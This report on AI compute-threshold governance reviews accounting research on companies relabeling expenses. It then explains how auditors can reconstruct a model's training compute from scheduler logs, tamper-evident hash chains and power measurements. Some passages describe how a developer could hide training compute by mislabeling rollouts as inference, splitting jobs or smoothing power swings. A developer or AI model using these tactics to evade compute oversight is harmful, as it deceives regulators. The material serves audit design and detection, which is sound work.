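Unexpected core earnings are the reported figure minus the predicted one. If companies hide ordinary expenses in special items, those with larger special items should have higher unexpected core earnings:

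**Unexpected core earnings = c + d × special items as a share of sales**

McVay found that each extra dollar of special items went with 2.2 cents of unexplained core earnings (d = 0.022). She concluded that about 2.2% of special items were really ordinary expenses. The average firm-year had $13.1 million of special items, which implies a shift of $287,000, or about half a cent per share. In the 8,043 firm-years with special items of at least 5% of sales, the average shift was $1.66 million, or almost three cents per share.

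The gain could also be innocent, because closing a bad factory makes a company more efficient. McVay therefore checked whether the gain lasted into the following year, as a real improvement should, or reversed as shifted expenses came back. On average, a little under half of the unexplained gain disappeared. All of it disappeared at companies with no special items in the second year, but none of it did at companies that had special items again, which gave them another chance to shift expenses.

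She also read the reports for 190 firm-years of large companies and separated charges in which companies could easily hide other expenses, such as restructuring costs, from those in which they could not, such as a loss on selling a building. d was 0.268 for the first group and close to zero for the second. The estimated shift was larger where companies had a stronger incentive, reaching 16.2% of special items among fast-growing companies that met analysts' forecasts exactly or beat them by a cent.

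### Could the model create the pattern by itself?

The main criticism, which McVay raised herself, is that the model includes this year's accruals, and many special items are themselves accruals. For example, writing down the value of a factory lowers profit without any cash leaving the company. She included accruals because companies with special items are often performing very badly, and accruals help the model allow for that.

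Suppose two companies are identical except that one writes down a factory by 10% of sales, which lowers its accruals by 10 points. The typical value of b₄ was 0.18, so the model predicts core earnings 1.8 points lower for that company. The write-down is a special item, so it doesn't change the company's actual core earnings. The company therefore has 1.8 points of unexpected core earnings, even though it hasn't shifted any expenses.

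McVay's check on the following year has the same problem. It uses a second model to predict the change in core earnings, in which low accruals in one year predict an improvement in the next, with a typical coefficient of −0.15. The model therefore predicts that the company with the write-down will improve by 1.5 points. If its core earnings stay level, it appears to have had a reversal.

When McVay removed accruals from both models, the estimate of d went from 0.022 to −0.174, and core earnings rose unexpectedly in the following year instead of falling. She argued that without accruals the model could not allow for how badly these companies were doing. But in the 190 firm-years she had checked by hand, d was still positive for the charges that could hide expenses, though only weakly significant, and the reversal was larger than before.

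*Managing Earnings Using Classification Shifting* (Fan, Barua and colleagues, 2010) addressed the problem with quarterly data and a model that left out current accruals, so those accruals could not have produced the results in the way critics feared. The paper still found shifting. It found more in the fourth quarter than in the other three, and more where companies seemed to have less room to manage profits through accruals.

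Abdalla and Clubb (2024), in *Classification shifting using income-decreasing special items*, tested for the bias directly. Using an improved model, they found strong evidence of shifting and rejected the explanation that including accruals had caused the original result. A conference paper, *Classification Shifting*, allowed for another innocent explanation, that struggling companies temporarily cut spending, and still found shifting, but less than McVay's model suggests. Barua, Lin and Sbaraglia (2010), in *Earnings management using discontinued operations*, found that companies also move operating expenses into the results of businesses they are closing or selling.

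Together, these studies make it likely that some companies shift expenses, but the amount is very uncertain. Cain, Kolev and McVay (2018) estimated in *Detecting Opportunistic Special Items* that misclassified expenses make up about a third of special items, around fifteen times McVay's original figure. They used a different method and a broader definition, which includes expenses that belonged in earlier or later years.

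Some researchers doubt that the pattern involves misconduct. *A Theory of Classification* presents a mathematical model in which a company ranks its gains and losses by how likely they are to recur, then chooses where to draw the line between core and special items. It can't classify an item as core if it classifies a more lasting one as special. Companies whose losses really are temporary classify them as special, which gives investors accurate information. Losses therefore end up among the special items more often than gains do, even though no company has misreported anything.

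The argument is a good reason not to treat every lopsided set of accounts as fraud. It doesn't justify what Borden did, because marketing costs recur every year and belong above the line wherever a company draws it. It also holds only if an auditor or a court can enforce the ranking.

### Research relabeling at a Chinese tax threshold

A closer parallel to a compute threshold comes from China, where companies that spend enough on research pay less tax. From 2008, a company certified as high-tech paid 15% corporate income tax instead of the usual 25%. To qualify, it had to spend at least 3%, 4% or 6% of its sales on research, with the highest threshold for the smallest companies. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studied the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011.

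They used a technique called bunching, which works in three steps:

1. Count the companies at each level of research spending, as a share of sales.
2. Fit a smooth curve to the counts well away from the threshold, and extend it across the gap to estimate how many companies would be at each level without the tax cut.
3. Compare the curve with the real counts. If the tax cut changed what companies report, there will be too few just below the threshold and too many at or just above it.

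Chen and colleagues chose the width of the gap so that the number of companies missing below the threshold matched the surplus above it. Companies of each size clustered at the threshold for that size and not at the other two. Large foreign-owned companies, which had low tax rates before 2008, began clustering at their threshold only after they lost those rates. Within the affected range, the tax cut raised average reported research in 2011 by about 25% for large companies, 17% for medium ones and 10% for small ones.

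Bunching alone can't show whether the extra research was real. The researchers tested this using the fact that Chinese accounts list research as part of administrative expenses. If a company relabels office salaries or travel as research, its other administrative expenses should fall by the same amount. At the threshold, these expenses dropped by 0.8% of sales for large companies, or about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify. They dropped by 1.3% of sales for medium companies and 1.4% for small ones. Sales didn't change abruptly at the threshold, so companies don't seem to have understated them to make research look like a larger share.

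The drop doesn't measure relabeling alone, because the companies that choose to qualify differ from those that don't. Chen and colleagues therefore built a model in which each company can do more research, relabel other expenses or ignore the tax cut. They adjusted it until 30,000 simulated companies reproduced the main patterns in the data for large companies. In the model, relabeling accounted for 24.2% of the research that participating companies reported. The share ranged from 4.3% for the company at the 10th percentile to 42.3% at the 90th.

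The bunching and the drop in other expenses are visible in the raw data, but the 24.2% estimate depends on the model. Some of the drop could be genuine, for instance if companies moved money from administration into research or corrected earlier undercounting of research. When the researchers assumed that a quarter of the drop was genuine, their other main estimates barely changed.

Two of their findings matter for designing a threshold. In the model, overstating research by a little is easy, but it gets much harder as the overstatement grows, so relabeling is most useful to a company that is already close to the threshold. Companies also relabel more when the reward is larger. With the threshold at 6%, cutting the special tax rate from 21% to 10% would raise the relabeled share by almost 10 percentage points.

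### Costs charged to the wrong government contract

Companies that work for the US government can gain by moving costs between contracts. Under a fixed-price contract, the company pays for any overrun, while under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays the company's allowable costs plus a fee. If a company charges $2 million of engineers' time on a fixed-price radar contract to a cost-reimbursement missile contract, its payroll is unchanged, but the government pays the $2 million.

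A company can also shift costs less obviously through an overhead pool, which collects indirect costs, such as rent and general research, and spreads them over all of the company's contracts. Suppose the company charges $1 million of the radar work to the pool as research, and cost-reimbursement contracts bear 60% of the pool. The government then pays $600,000 that the company should have paid itself.

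The evidence for a charge is often a worker's timesheet. Workers fill in their own timesheets, just as people running computing jobs enter the account names, and both seldom have a reason to care about what they enter. The Defense Contract Audit Agency therefore makes unannounced floor checks, in which auditors ask workers what they are doing and compare the answers with their timesheets.

In December 1985, federal prosecutors charged the weapons maker General Dynamics with moving cost overruns on a prototype anti-aircraft gun into overhead accounts for research and bid preparation. They dropped the case in June 1987, after concluding that the contract was looser than they had believed and might have allowed the company to book the costs that way.

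Cost Accounting Standard 402 is one rule that limits this kind of shifting. It requires a contractor to treat costs with the same purpose in similar circumstances the same way, either charging all of them directly to contracts or putting all of them in a pool. For example, a contractor that has always put travel in the overhead pool can't charge one new contract directly for its engineers' trips while similar trips for other contracts stay in the pool. That would charge the new contract for its own travel and a share of the travel for other contracts.

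The standard leaves room for argument over what counts as the same purpose or like circumstances. It also requires consistency rather than accuracy. A similar rule for compute would stop a developer from counting rollouts for one model and omitting them for the next, but it would still let the developer omit them for both.

### How far the comparison with compute holds

Developers can shift compute between categories in much the same way. Relabeling a job doesn't change a developer's total computation, just as relabeling costs didn't change Borden's net profit. In both cases, outsiders care about one category, and the company's own staff decide what goes in it. There is also no later correction, since a job left out of one model's total doesn't have to reappear in the next model's.

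The unchanged total is much less useful to outsiders in the case of AI compute, though. Borden's marketing costs had to appear somewhere in its published accounts, and Chen and colleagues could see other expenses fall as research rose. AI developers generally publish no such breakdown of their computation, so a job moved out of the training total need not appear in any other published figure. Outsiders might partly make up for this by comparing the total with a company's spending or its stock of chips.

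Small samples are another obstacle. Special items explained just 0.03% of the variation in unexpected core earnings, so McVay's main result was statistically clear only because her sample was so large. Her estimate was 4.6 times its standard error. With 100 observations instead of 76,901, the same effect would have been about 0.17 times its standard error, too small to distinguish from chance. But in her hand-checked sample, 190 firm-years were enough once she had sorted the charges by type. For compute, a detailed breakdown for each of a few dozen models would probably be more useful than only a total for each.

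Bunching has a similar problem. A cluster of models just below 10^26 FLOP would be suspicious, but developers publish too few compute totals to estimate the distribution reliably. A cluster could also mean that developers trained smaller models to avoid the rules, which is legal. Investigators would need a second sign, such as an unusual amount of "research" or "inference" compute at the companies just below the threshold.

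McVay's models also relied on a company's past results. Last year's core earnings are a good guide to this year's, and an expense that a company hides one year usually returns the next. Training runs don't repeat in this way, because a developer may use ten times as much compute on its next model or switch from pretraining to reinforcement learning. An unexpected total or a later reversal would therefore be weak evidence that compute had been misclassified.

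Public companies must have their accounts audited every year, but Cain and colleagues note that auditors often let a misclassification stand. Chinese companies that wanted the tax cut had to apply and undergo a special audit, which let the authorities concentrate on a small group. Developers that relabel compute to stay below a threshold don't have to apply for anything, so a regulator that inspected only the developers that had reported crossing it would miss them.

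Accountants have argued about their categories for decades, and regulators have punished companies for putting costs in the wrong ones. The compute categories are only a few years old, and the state laws leave several of them unsettled. Until they are settled, an investigator who finds a borderline job booked as "research" could face the same difficulty as the prosecutors of General Dynamics.

The sizes of these shifts don't provide an estimate of how much compute AI companies relabel, either. McVay's average shift was about 0.02% of average sales, while relabeling made up about a quarter of the research that participating Chinese companies reported. The rewards were also very different, about a cent per share for McVay's companies and 10 percentage points off the tax rate for the Chinese ones. Nobody has measured the equivalent reward for an AI developer that stays under a compute threshold.

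## Reconstructing a model's training compute from scheduler logs

An auditor who doubts a reported total can recalculate it from the records of individual jobs. The auditor works backward from the released weights to find the jobs that count under the lineage test, then adds up their computation, however the company labeled them. The auditor needs the company's cooperation because outsiders can't see these records.

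### Six steps

| Step | Slurm fields | Kubernetes metadata | Other records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Obtain the raw job records | All fields, for every cluster and restart | Saved copies of pod records | List of clusters and cloud accounts |
| 2. Check them against the hardware | NodeList, AllocTRES, Start, End | Machine, GPUs requested, start and end times | Hardware inventory, cloud bills |
| 3. Join jobs to files and code | JobID, SLUID, WorkDir, SubmitLine | Pod ID, container image, command | Experiment tracker, file stores, code repository |
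| 4. Trace back from the released weights | None | None | Which job wrote and read each file |
| 5. Convert chip-hours to FLOP | AllocTRES, Elapsed | GPUs requested, running time | Model size, token counts, utilization |
| 6. Compare with the reported total and labels | Account, WCKey, Partition, QOS | Namespace, labels, priority | The query behind the reported total |

SchedMD's *sacct*, the manual for the command that displays Slurm's job records, lists more than 100 fields. NodeList shows which machines a job used, AllocTRES shows the chips and other resources it received, and QOS shows its class of service, which can affect its priority. The SLUID identifies one run of a job, so it changes if the job restarts. WorkDir is the folder the job ran in, and SubmitLine is the command that started it. No field identifies a model, a checkpoint or a dataset, so step 4 depends entirely on other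 records.

### Getting all the records

The default output of Slurm's `sacct` command would badly mislead an auditor. It covers only one cluster, starts at midnight that day, and shows ordinary users only their own jobs. If Slurm has requeued and restarted a job, the output includes only the latest run. For example, a pretraining job that holds 10,000 chips for 60 days and restarts every three days under the same job number uses 14.4 million chip-hours, but the default output shows only 720,000. The auditor has to ask for duplicate records, all users, all clusters and the full period.

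The auditor also needs records of jobs that didn't finish. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes an 800-GPU Slurm cluster in Japan that a single language model project used for continued pretraining, fine-tuning and evaluation. Cancelled jobs took 73.5% of its GPU time and failed jobs only 0.3%. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (Hu et al., 2024) reports that completed jobs used only 20% to 30% of GPU resources at Shanghai AI Laboratory. Engineers probably stop many long runs by hand once they have the checkpoint they want, so a cancelled job may have produced the released weights. An audit of completed jobs alone would miss most of the compute.

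### Checking the records against the hardware

Every chip-hour the company owned or rented should appear somewhere:

**Chips × hours = hours in jobs + idle hours + hours out of service**

For the invented developer, both sides should come to 648 million. If the records cover less, the auditor can't assume that the rest was idle.

The largest public trace, released by Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale*, covers six months on a cluster of 155,410 GPUs in 37,707 servers at the Chinese company Alibaba. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) compared the trace's job table with its list of machines. The table listed no jobs for 347 machines, and the jobs it did list totalled 255 million GPU-hours, or 43.4% of those available. The paper concludes that the cluster had enough capacity overall, but Li and colleagues report that jobs occupied 93% of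 its GPUs on average.

Missing records probably explain most of the difference. Meiyi Li (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Flexibility*, tried to match each stretch of work in the same trace to a submission record. Only 47.1% of the stretches matched, covering 58.8% of GPU-hours. From day 110, almost everything matched, and those last 75 days contained 252 million GPU-hours. *Ineffective Occupancy* counted only slightly more for the whole six months, so its job table probably has little from the first 109 days.

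Even a public summary can fail this kind of check. According to Hu and colleagues, the two Shanghai clusters ran about 684,000 GPU jobs and 410,000 CPU-only jobs. *AcmeTrace*, the public release of the data, has the same number of CPU-only jobs but only 470,497 GPU jobs, 31% fewer. The laboratory may have filtered the data before releasing it, but an auditor would need to know what it removed.

A second set of measurements can confirm that the logs are complete. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) compared 2021 Slurm records with power measurements from a 448-GPU cluster at MIT. The two disagreed at first because the power data used US Eastern time and Slurm used Coordinated Universal Time. After the researchers aligned the timestamps, the median ratio of GPUs with measurements to GPUs in Slurm's records was 1.00, and the ratio was at least 0.86 in 90%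 of minutes. An auditor should compare totals over weeks, because a normal mismatch in any one minute could be larger than the invented developer's rollouts, which take 6% of its chip-hours.

### Linking jobs to the model

For *OmniPilot* (2026), Balamurugan and Bush collected records of 500,000 Slurm jobs from an AI cluster at Harvard, hoping to predict how fast language models would run on it. They found that the records showed how each job used a GPU but not what it was running. They could identify only 903 jobs as resembling vLLM, a widely used inference program.

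Researchers usually infer a job's purpose from its labels. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) sorted academic jobs into training, serving and batch inference by searching their metadata for keywords, and Hu and colleagues used job names and the division that ran each job. These methods are fine for studying a cluster, but an audit can't rely on them because it is testing whether the labels are correct.

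The auditor needs to know which checkpoint a job loaded, which data it read, which code it ran and which files it wrote. Many teams keep some of this in an experiment tracker, a program that saves the settings and results of each run. Storage systems may log which job opened a file, and a code repository can show the training code as it stood on a given date. Slurm's SubmitLine field records the command used to submit the job, which may name a settings file, although somebody may have edited that file since. Slurm saves the script that launched a job only if an administrator has turned this on. In Kubernetes, the exact version of the container image shows which software ran.

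With these links, the auditor can trace the model's history:

1. Compute a hash of the released weights (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does) and find the job that wrote a matching file.
2. List every checkpoint, dataset and set of scores that job used, including anything another job sent it directly.
3. Find the job that produced each one, and repeat the process for that job.
4. Stop each branch at material from outside the company or at a lesson that only people carried over.
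5. Add the candidates and tests that the company used to choose which weights to release.

Each job counts once, even if the auditor reaches it by several routes. The auditor should also report coverage, the share of the cluster's chip-hours that the records link to a known purpose. Counting jobs instead of chip-hours can give a very different answer, as the two percentages for the Alibaba trace show.

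*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a model for Indian languages, includes a short ledger of this kind, listing the chip-hours for each stage of the "released lineage". The total is about 53,200, including about 25,100 for the main phase of continued pretraining, 17,200 for fine-tuning and 763 for the released reinforcement learning run.

The ledger is unusually open, but it doesn't give a legal total for training compute. It leaves out discarded runs, retries, experimental branches, the compute that produced the weights from which continued pretraining started, and "translation inference". The EU's guidelines would count the compute that generated the translations if the developers trained on them and kept them private. The entry for the long-context stage includes time spent starting up and recovering from failures, so an auditor would have to check whether the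 other entries do too.

### From chip-hours to operations

For each traced job, the auditor should use the parameter estimate if the training log has token counts, and check it against the hardware estimate. Without token counts, the auditor has to rely on the hardware estimate and a measured utilization.

The hardware estimate also requires each chip's peak rate. The Alibaba trace includes 13 kinds of chip, so a count of "8 GPUs" is not enough, and the auditor may have to look up the machine in the inventory.

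The utilization figure has to cover the same hours as the job. Balamurugan and Bush found that average activity on a GPU's cores rose from 21% to 51% when they left out the time a job spent starting up. Applying the 51% figure to the whole job would overstate its work by a factor of about 2.4. Core activity is not the same as utilization, but the same mistake is possible with both.

### What ordinary records look like

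The Shanghai study is the best-known picture of a cluster built for language models, but it is now history. Its data are from March to August 2023, before reasoning models made reinforcement learning a large part of training. The laboratory had two clusters, Seren and Kalos, with 4,704 GPUs in total. The table adds the Japanese cluster, where the published split is by size of job:

| Cluster | Work | Share of jobs | Share of GPU time |
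|---|---|---|---|
| Kalos | Pretraining | 3.2% | 94.0% |
| Kalos | Evaluation | 92.9% | 0.8% |
| Seren | Pretraining | 0.9% | 69.5% |
| SAKURAONE | Jobs on 17 or more machines | 3.3% | 73.3% |

Evaluation jobs in Shanghai typically used fewer than four GPUs, while pretraining jobs often used more than 100. The median job lasted two minutes. Even among pretraining jobs, fewer than 5% lasted longer than a day, because failures kept interrupting them. One model's pretraining can therefore appear as dozens of separate jobs.

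Alibaba's 2025 trace looks quite different because the cluster also serves customers. Online inference made up 54.6% of the workload, offline inference 21.6%, training 19.5% and development 3.4%. The median job lasted five hours. The largest job for a generative model used more than 2,000 GPUs at once and over 800,000 GPU-hours in total.

Alibaba's "offline inference" category includes both evaluation and data generation, which an auditor applying EU rules would have to separate. Users also chose the job types themselves. None of these traces covers the pretraining of a leading developer's largest model, and Li and colleagues say that Alibaba's biggest foundation models usually train on separate clusters. The traces are therefore useful as a guide to patterns, but their percentages shouldn't serve as limits for a company like OpenAI.

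### Warning signs

An "evaluation" job that holds 4,000 chips for three weeks uses about 2 million chip-hours, more than 20 times as many as all the evaluation on Kalos in six months, which used at most about 85,000. On H100s at 40% utilization, the job would perform about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, more than a quarter of the EU threshold. It could be genuine evaluation, because testing today's agents takes far more compute than testing the models of 2023, but the auditor should find out what happened to its output.

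Several other patterns deserve the same attention:

| Pattern | Why it is unusual |
|---|---|
| "Offline inference" that other jobs can't interrupt | At Alibaba, 98.6% of offline inference had low priority |
| "Evaluation" that writes new checkpoints | A test doesn't need to change the weights |
| "Inference" that starts and stops with a training job | Customers don't normally follow a training schedule |
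| A "failed" or "cancelled" run whose checkpoint another job loads | The work continued under another record |
| Many labels edited shortly before a filing | The edits may have changed the reported total |

A company could avoid the size test by splitting the work into small jobs. The same 2 million chip-hours could appear as 250,000 jobs, each using eight chips for an hour, and look much like a busy evaluation team's workload. Generating rollouts and synthetic data is easy to split this way, so the auditor should group jobs by user, folder, container image and command before applying the size test.

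### Finding the 40 million chip-hours

Suppose the invented developer ran pretraining and weight updates on Slurm, under an account named after the model. It ran the rollouts on Kubernetes for about six weeks, using 5,000 pods with eight chips each, and labeled every pod "inference".

An auditor can trace the released weights to the last update job, and follow its checkpoints back to the start of pretraining. These jobs account for 80 million chip-hours and 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, the same total the developer reported. An auditor who followed only checkpoint files would stop here and find nothing wrong. But the servers sent rollouts directly from their memory to the trainer's, so there are no rollout files. The Slurm record for the update job covers only the trainer's chips, and the pod records don't mention the trainer.

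The trainer's input log links each rollout pod to the training run. For each batch, it lists the rollouts the trainer received, the ID of the pod that generated each one and the version of the weights the pod was using. The auditor matches those IDs to the saved Kubernetes records, which give each pod's machine, chips and running time. The matched pods used 40 million chip-hours, and including their compute raises the model's total to 1.06 × 10^26 FLOP.

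If the developer has deleted the input log, a record of which servers received each new version of the weights would be almost as good. Without either, the auditor could still see that 5,000 pods started and stopped at the same times as the trainer. That is only circumstantial evidence, since a product trial could also run for six weeks.

The total is so sensitive to utilization that even a complete trace might not show whether the model passed the American threshold. If pretraining ran at 32% utilization instead of 35%, the total would be about 9.8 × 10^25, with every rollout included.

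### Work that the scheduler doesn't see

A scheduler records a long-lived service as a single job, even if it handles many tasks. A company might run an inference server from January to June, while customers, evaluators and a trainer all send it requests. Interactive development sessions, the longest-running tasks in Alibaba's trace, can also combine different kinds of work in one record. To divide a service's chip-hours, the auditor needs its request log, with the sender and number of tokens for each request. If a trainer's requests made up a quarter of the tokens, a quarter of the chip-hours is a reasonable first estimate. It would be less accurate if the trainer's requests were much longer than the customers', or had a larger share of output tokens.

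Work can also be missing from the logs because it ran somewhere else. The Shanghai laboratory used Slurm on one cluster and Kubernetes on another, and served its models from a third. A model could easily pass through all three, and job numbers from one system don't identify jobs in another. Checkpoint hashes are more useful for tracking the model, because they stay the same when someone copies a file between clusters. Work on rented chips has to be traced the same way, and the bills at least show that the chips were rented.

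Routine maintenance can erase recorded computing time too. Slurm sometimes fails to record that a job has ended, so its database still lists the job as running. According to Slurm's manual, an administrator can close such an entry with a command that sets the job's end time to the latest of its submission, eligibility and start times. For a job that ran, this is normally the start time, so its recorded length becomes zero. A three-week run on 4,000 chips would lose all 2 million of its chip-hours from the log, even if nobody meant to hide them. The hardware check should catch this, because the log would show no job on those chips for three weeks while they drew far more power than idle ones.

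To find edited labels, the auditor can compare the current database with old backups or archives. Slurm can also list the transactions in its accounting database for a given period, which may show who made a change. Kubernetes can log every request to change a label, but only if an administrator has configured it to.

### How much to sample

Tracing every job in a large company may be impractical, so auditors would probably sample. It is better to pick chip-hours at random and trace whichever job was using the chip than to pick jobs at random, because large jobs are then more likely to come up. On Kalos, where pretraining was 3.2% of jobs, a random sample of 50 jobs would have had about a 20% chance of including no pretraining.

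Suppose 240 million of the invented developer's chip-hours have the label "inference", including the 40 million for rollouts. The auditor traces n randomly chosen chip-hours and finds that a share p went into the model. The standard error is:

**√(p × (1 − p) / n)**

With a sample of 100 chip-hours and a true share of one sixth, the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of about 22 million to 58 million chip-hours. That range is wide, but it puts the model's total between about 1.03 and 1.09 × 10^26 FLOP, so the auditor could conclude that the model passed the threshold if the utilization figures were right.

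A smaller omission is harder to find. The developer could hide a total just above 10^26 by leaving out only 7 million chip-hours of rollouts. If the developer put only those 7 million rollout chip-hours in the "inference" category, a sample of 100 chip-hours would have about a 5% chance of missing all of them, and would typically include only three. These calculations also assume that the auditor can trace every chip-hour in the sample. If the records for ten of them are missing, the auditor should give one total that counts those ten and one that doesn't.

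### What tamper-evident logs can fix

A company can make later changes to its logs detectable by chaining the records together. Each new entry includes a hash calculated from the new record and the previous hash:

**hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, recordₙ)**

H is a function that gives a completely different result if anything in its input changes. If someone edits a job record from January, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. The company could recalculate the whole chain to hide the edit, so it has to give the latest hash to an outsider regularly, perhaps every day. The outsider learns nothing useful about the jobs from the hash, but can later use it to check whether the company has changed any earlier record.

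Linking the log's records in a hash chain would expose most of the edits that ordinary schedulers allow, such as renaming a WCKey or reducing the number of chips recorded for a finished job. Deleting a record would also break the chain. The company could still correct honest mistakes by adding an entry that gives the old value, the new value and the reason.

The chain can't show that a record was true in the first place. The invented developer's pods were labeled "inference" from the moment they started, so a perfect chain would preserve the wrong label. It would also miss any cluster the company never connected to it, and any work inside a long-lived service that logs only its start and end. The hardware inventory is still needed to find missing chips.

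Which records go into the chain matters more. With scheduler records alone, an auditor can confirm that the 5,000 pods existed but not what they were for. If the chain also contains the hash of each checkpoint and the trainer's input log, the developer can delete the rollouts to save space and still keep the evidence that they went into the model.

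## Telling training from inference by hardware measurements

Chip measurements, unlike job records, don't depend on how the job was labeled. Training a large model and serving customers usually load the hardware differently, and recent studies have distinguished the two with high accuracy. But the rollouts used in training are inference at the hardware level, so a compute total can be wrong even when the measurements behind it are correct.

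### Why the loads differ

In large-scale training, thousands of chips work on different parts of the same batch. Each chip calculates gradients, which indicate how the weights should change, and the chips then exchange and combine them before the next step begins. Power is high while the chips calculate and falls while they communicate. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on power supplies for AI data centers, reports an 80% drop for an H100. Because the chips do this in sync, the whole building's power demand rises and falls too. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites production measurements in which these swings repeated every one to tens of seconds. The training program also occasionally saves checkpoints, which causes bursts of writing to storage.

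Serving has no shared step of this kind. Requests often arrive in bursts, as *AI Load Dynamics* (2025) describes, and the server constantly adds requests to its batch and removes finished ones. Token generation therefore has no steady frequency, according to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). In an earlier study cited by *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), inference also left about 21% of power capacity unused, compared with only 3% for training, because training's power peaks are synchronized.

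Memory traffic can also help distinguish training from inference. To generate a token, a chip reads the model's weights from memory and performs about two operations with each one. An H100 can read about 3.35 × 10^12 bytes and perform about 10^15 operations per second, or roughly 300 operations per byte. A 16-bit weight is two bytes, so a single request needs only about one operation per byte. The chip mostly waits for memory unless it handles hundreds of requests at once. In training, it uses each weight for thousands of tokens at a time, so it spends more of its time calculating.

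This difference disappears when a server reads a long prompt, because it processes many tokens at once, as in training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) compared the number of arithmetic operations per byte of memory traffic in training with that in 286 setups that weren't training, and 101 of the 286 fell within training's range. A single measurement of this ratio is therefore poor evidence of whether a server is training.

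Changes in the measurements over time are more useful. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found that the weight update distinguishes training most clearly, because it causes a brief, deep dip in power.

### Who can observe each signal

A developer that runs its own data center can record every signal in the table. The entries for cloud providers mostly follow *Governing Through the Cloud*, for which Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) interviewed six providers about what they collect. The storage entry is based on the assumption that a provider can measure the disks it runs.

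| Signal | Large-scale training | Serving customers | Cloud provider | Outside inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Regular swings | Follows demand | Already collects it | Can measure it with a meter |
| Chip activity | High, with regular pauses | Rises and falls with requests | Some collect it | Needs the operator's counters |
| Memory | Holds gradients and intermediate results | Speed limits text generation | Some collect it | Needs the operator's counters |
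| Network traffic | Heavy between chips, little to the outside | Requests come in and answers go out | Already collects it | Needs a network tap |
| Storage writes | Large checkpoints at intervals | Few large files | Can measure them if it runs the storage | Needs access to the storage |
| Duration | Weeks or months | Continuous | Has it in billing records | Can infer it from power |

Power is the hardware measurement that outsiders can take with the least help. The American utility Dominion found a cycle of about 0.40 Hz, or one swing every 2.5 seconds, in a year of its grid records, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026). People first mistook it for a stability problem. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) adds that if a developer spreads one training job over several campuses, the same rhythm appears in the power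 drawn at each site.

The rhythm may become harder to see from outside. Large power swings can damage equipment and destabilize the grid, so data centers have good reason to smooth them out. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that smoothing software completely removed training's pulses from a large cluster's power draw. *EasyRider* proposes hardware that would spread each sudden drop over tens of seconds. To see the rhythm, an inspector would then need a meter between that hardware and the chips.

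### What the classifier studies found

Early work classified jobs by model architecture rather than by whether they were training. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released measurements from 3,430 labeled deep learning jobs, with about 60 seconds of GPU data from each, and set aside a fifth of the data for testing. The jobs ran on a cluster with Nvidia V100 chips, according to *Developing a Series of AI Challenges* (2022). Heim and colleagues report that classifiers later reached 95% accuracy on this data in identifying which of ten architectures a job used. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed how to reliably distinguish training, inference and non-AI work as an unanswered question.

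Four studies from 2026 directly address whether hardware measurements can distinguish training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari used nine measurements that Nvidia's chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around a GPU's power cables. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also used a probe, but to test whether a chip was doing the work its operator had declared. Kimpson and colleagues simulated the power draw of a whole data center.

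| Study | Data | Classes | Result | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs, measured once a second | Training or not | 98.2% accuracy | Nine GPU models, at most eight GPUs per run |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings | Training, inference or non-AI work | 97% accuracy | One H200, tested on language models the classifier had not seen |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings | Declared work or not | Flagged at least 99.9% of undeclared training | One H200, one model with 168 million parameters |
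| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated five-minute power readings | Large training run or inference | Detected at least 96% of training, with 1% false alarms | No measurements from a real data center |

These are good results, but a classifier with 98% accuracy can still raise mostly false alarms when few of the jobs it checks are training. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. If an inspector applied it to 10,000 jobs labeled "inference", of which 100 were really training, it would correctly flag about 99 jobs and wrongly flag about 303, so only about a quarter of the alarms would be right.

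A classifier also needs to work on new equipment. Rahman and Tajdari left each GPU model out of the training data in turn, and accuracy on ordinary work was still at least 99.4%. The power-cable method was less reliable in a new setting. Kimpson ran two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp on his own recordings from the same type of GPU. One classified every sample of prompt reading as training, while the other made that mistake in only 2.4% of samples but missed some real training. An inspector could not have known in advance from the classifiers themselves which one to trust.

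Kimpson's own method does not need examples of training. He recorded the chip generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle, and fitted a model that flags anything unlike those recordings. On the test day, it caught all 188 episodes of undeclared training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But when he left prompt reading out of the recordings, the model flagged all prompt reading. A company serving dozens of AI models would have to record many kinds of work over several days. With only a few minutes of recordings from one day, the method flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

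An alarm in Kimpson's test means only that the work was undeclared. Non-AI work triggered it, and so did a training run that discarded every update, leaving the model unchanged.

Accuracy can also fall, sometimes sharply, when an operator deliberately disguises training.

### Measuring a whole data center

Kimpson and colleagues looked for the rhythm of training steps in a building's total power use. The rhythm drifts because each step takes as long as its slowest chip, and chips slow down when they overheat or a network link is congested. A test for one fixed frequency soon loses the signal, so the researchers used a method from sonar that follows a signal as its frequency changes.

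The meter has to be fast enough. If it averages power over τ seconds, it preserves this share of a swing that repeats f times a second:

**Share preserved = |sin(π × f × τ) / (π × f × τ)|**

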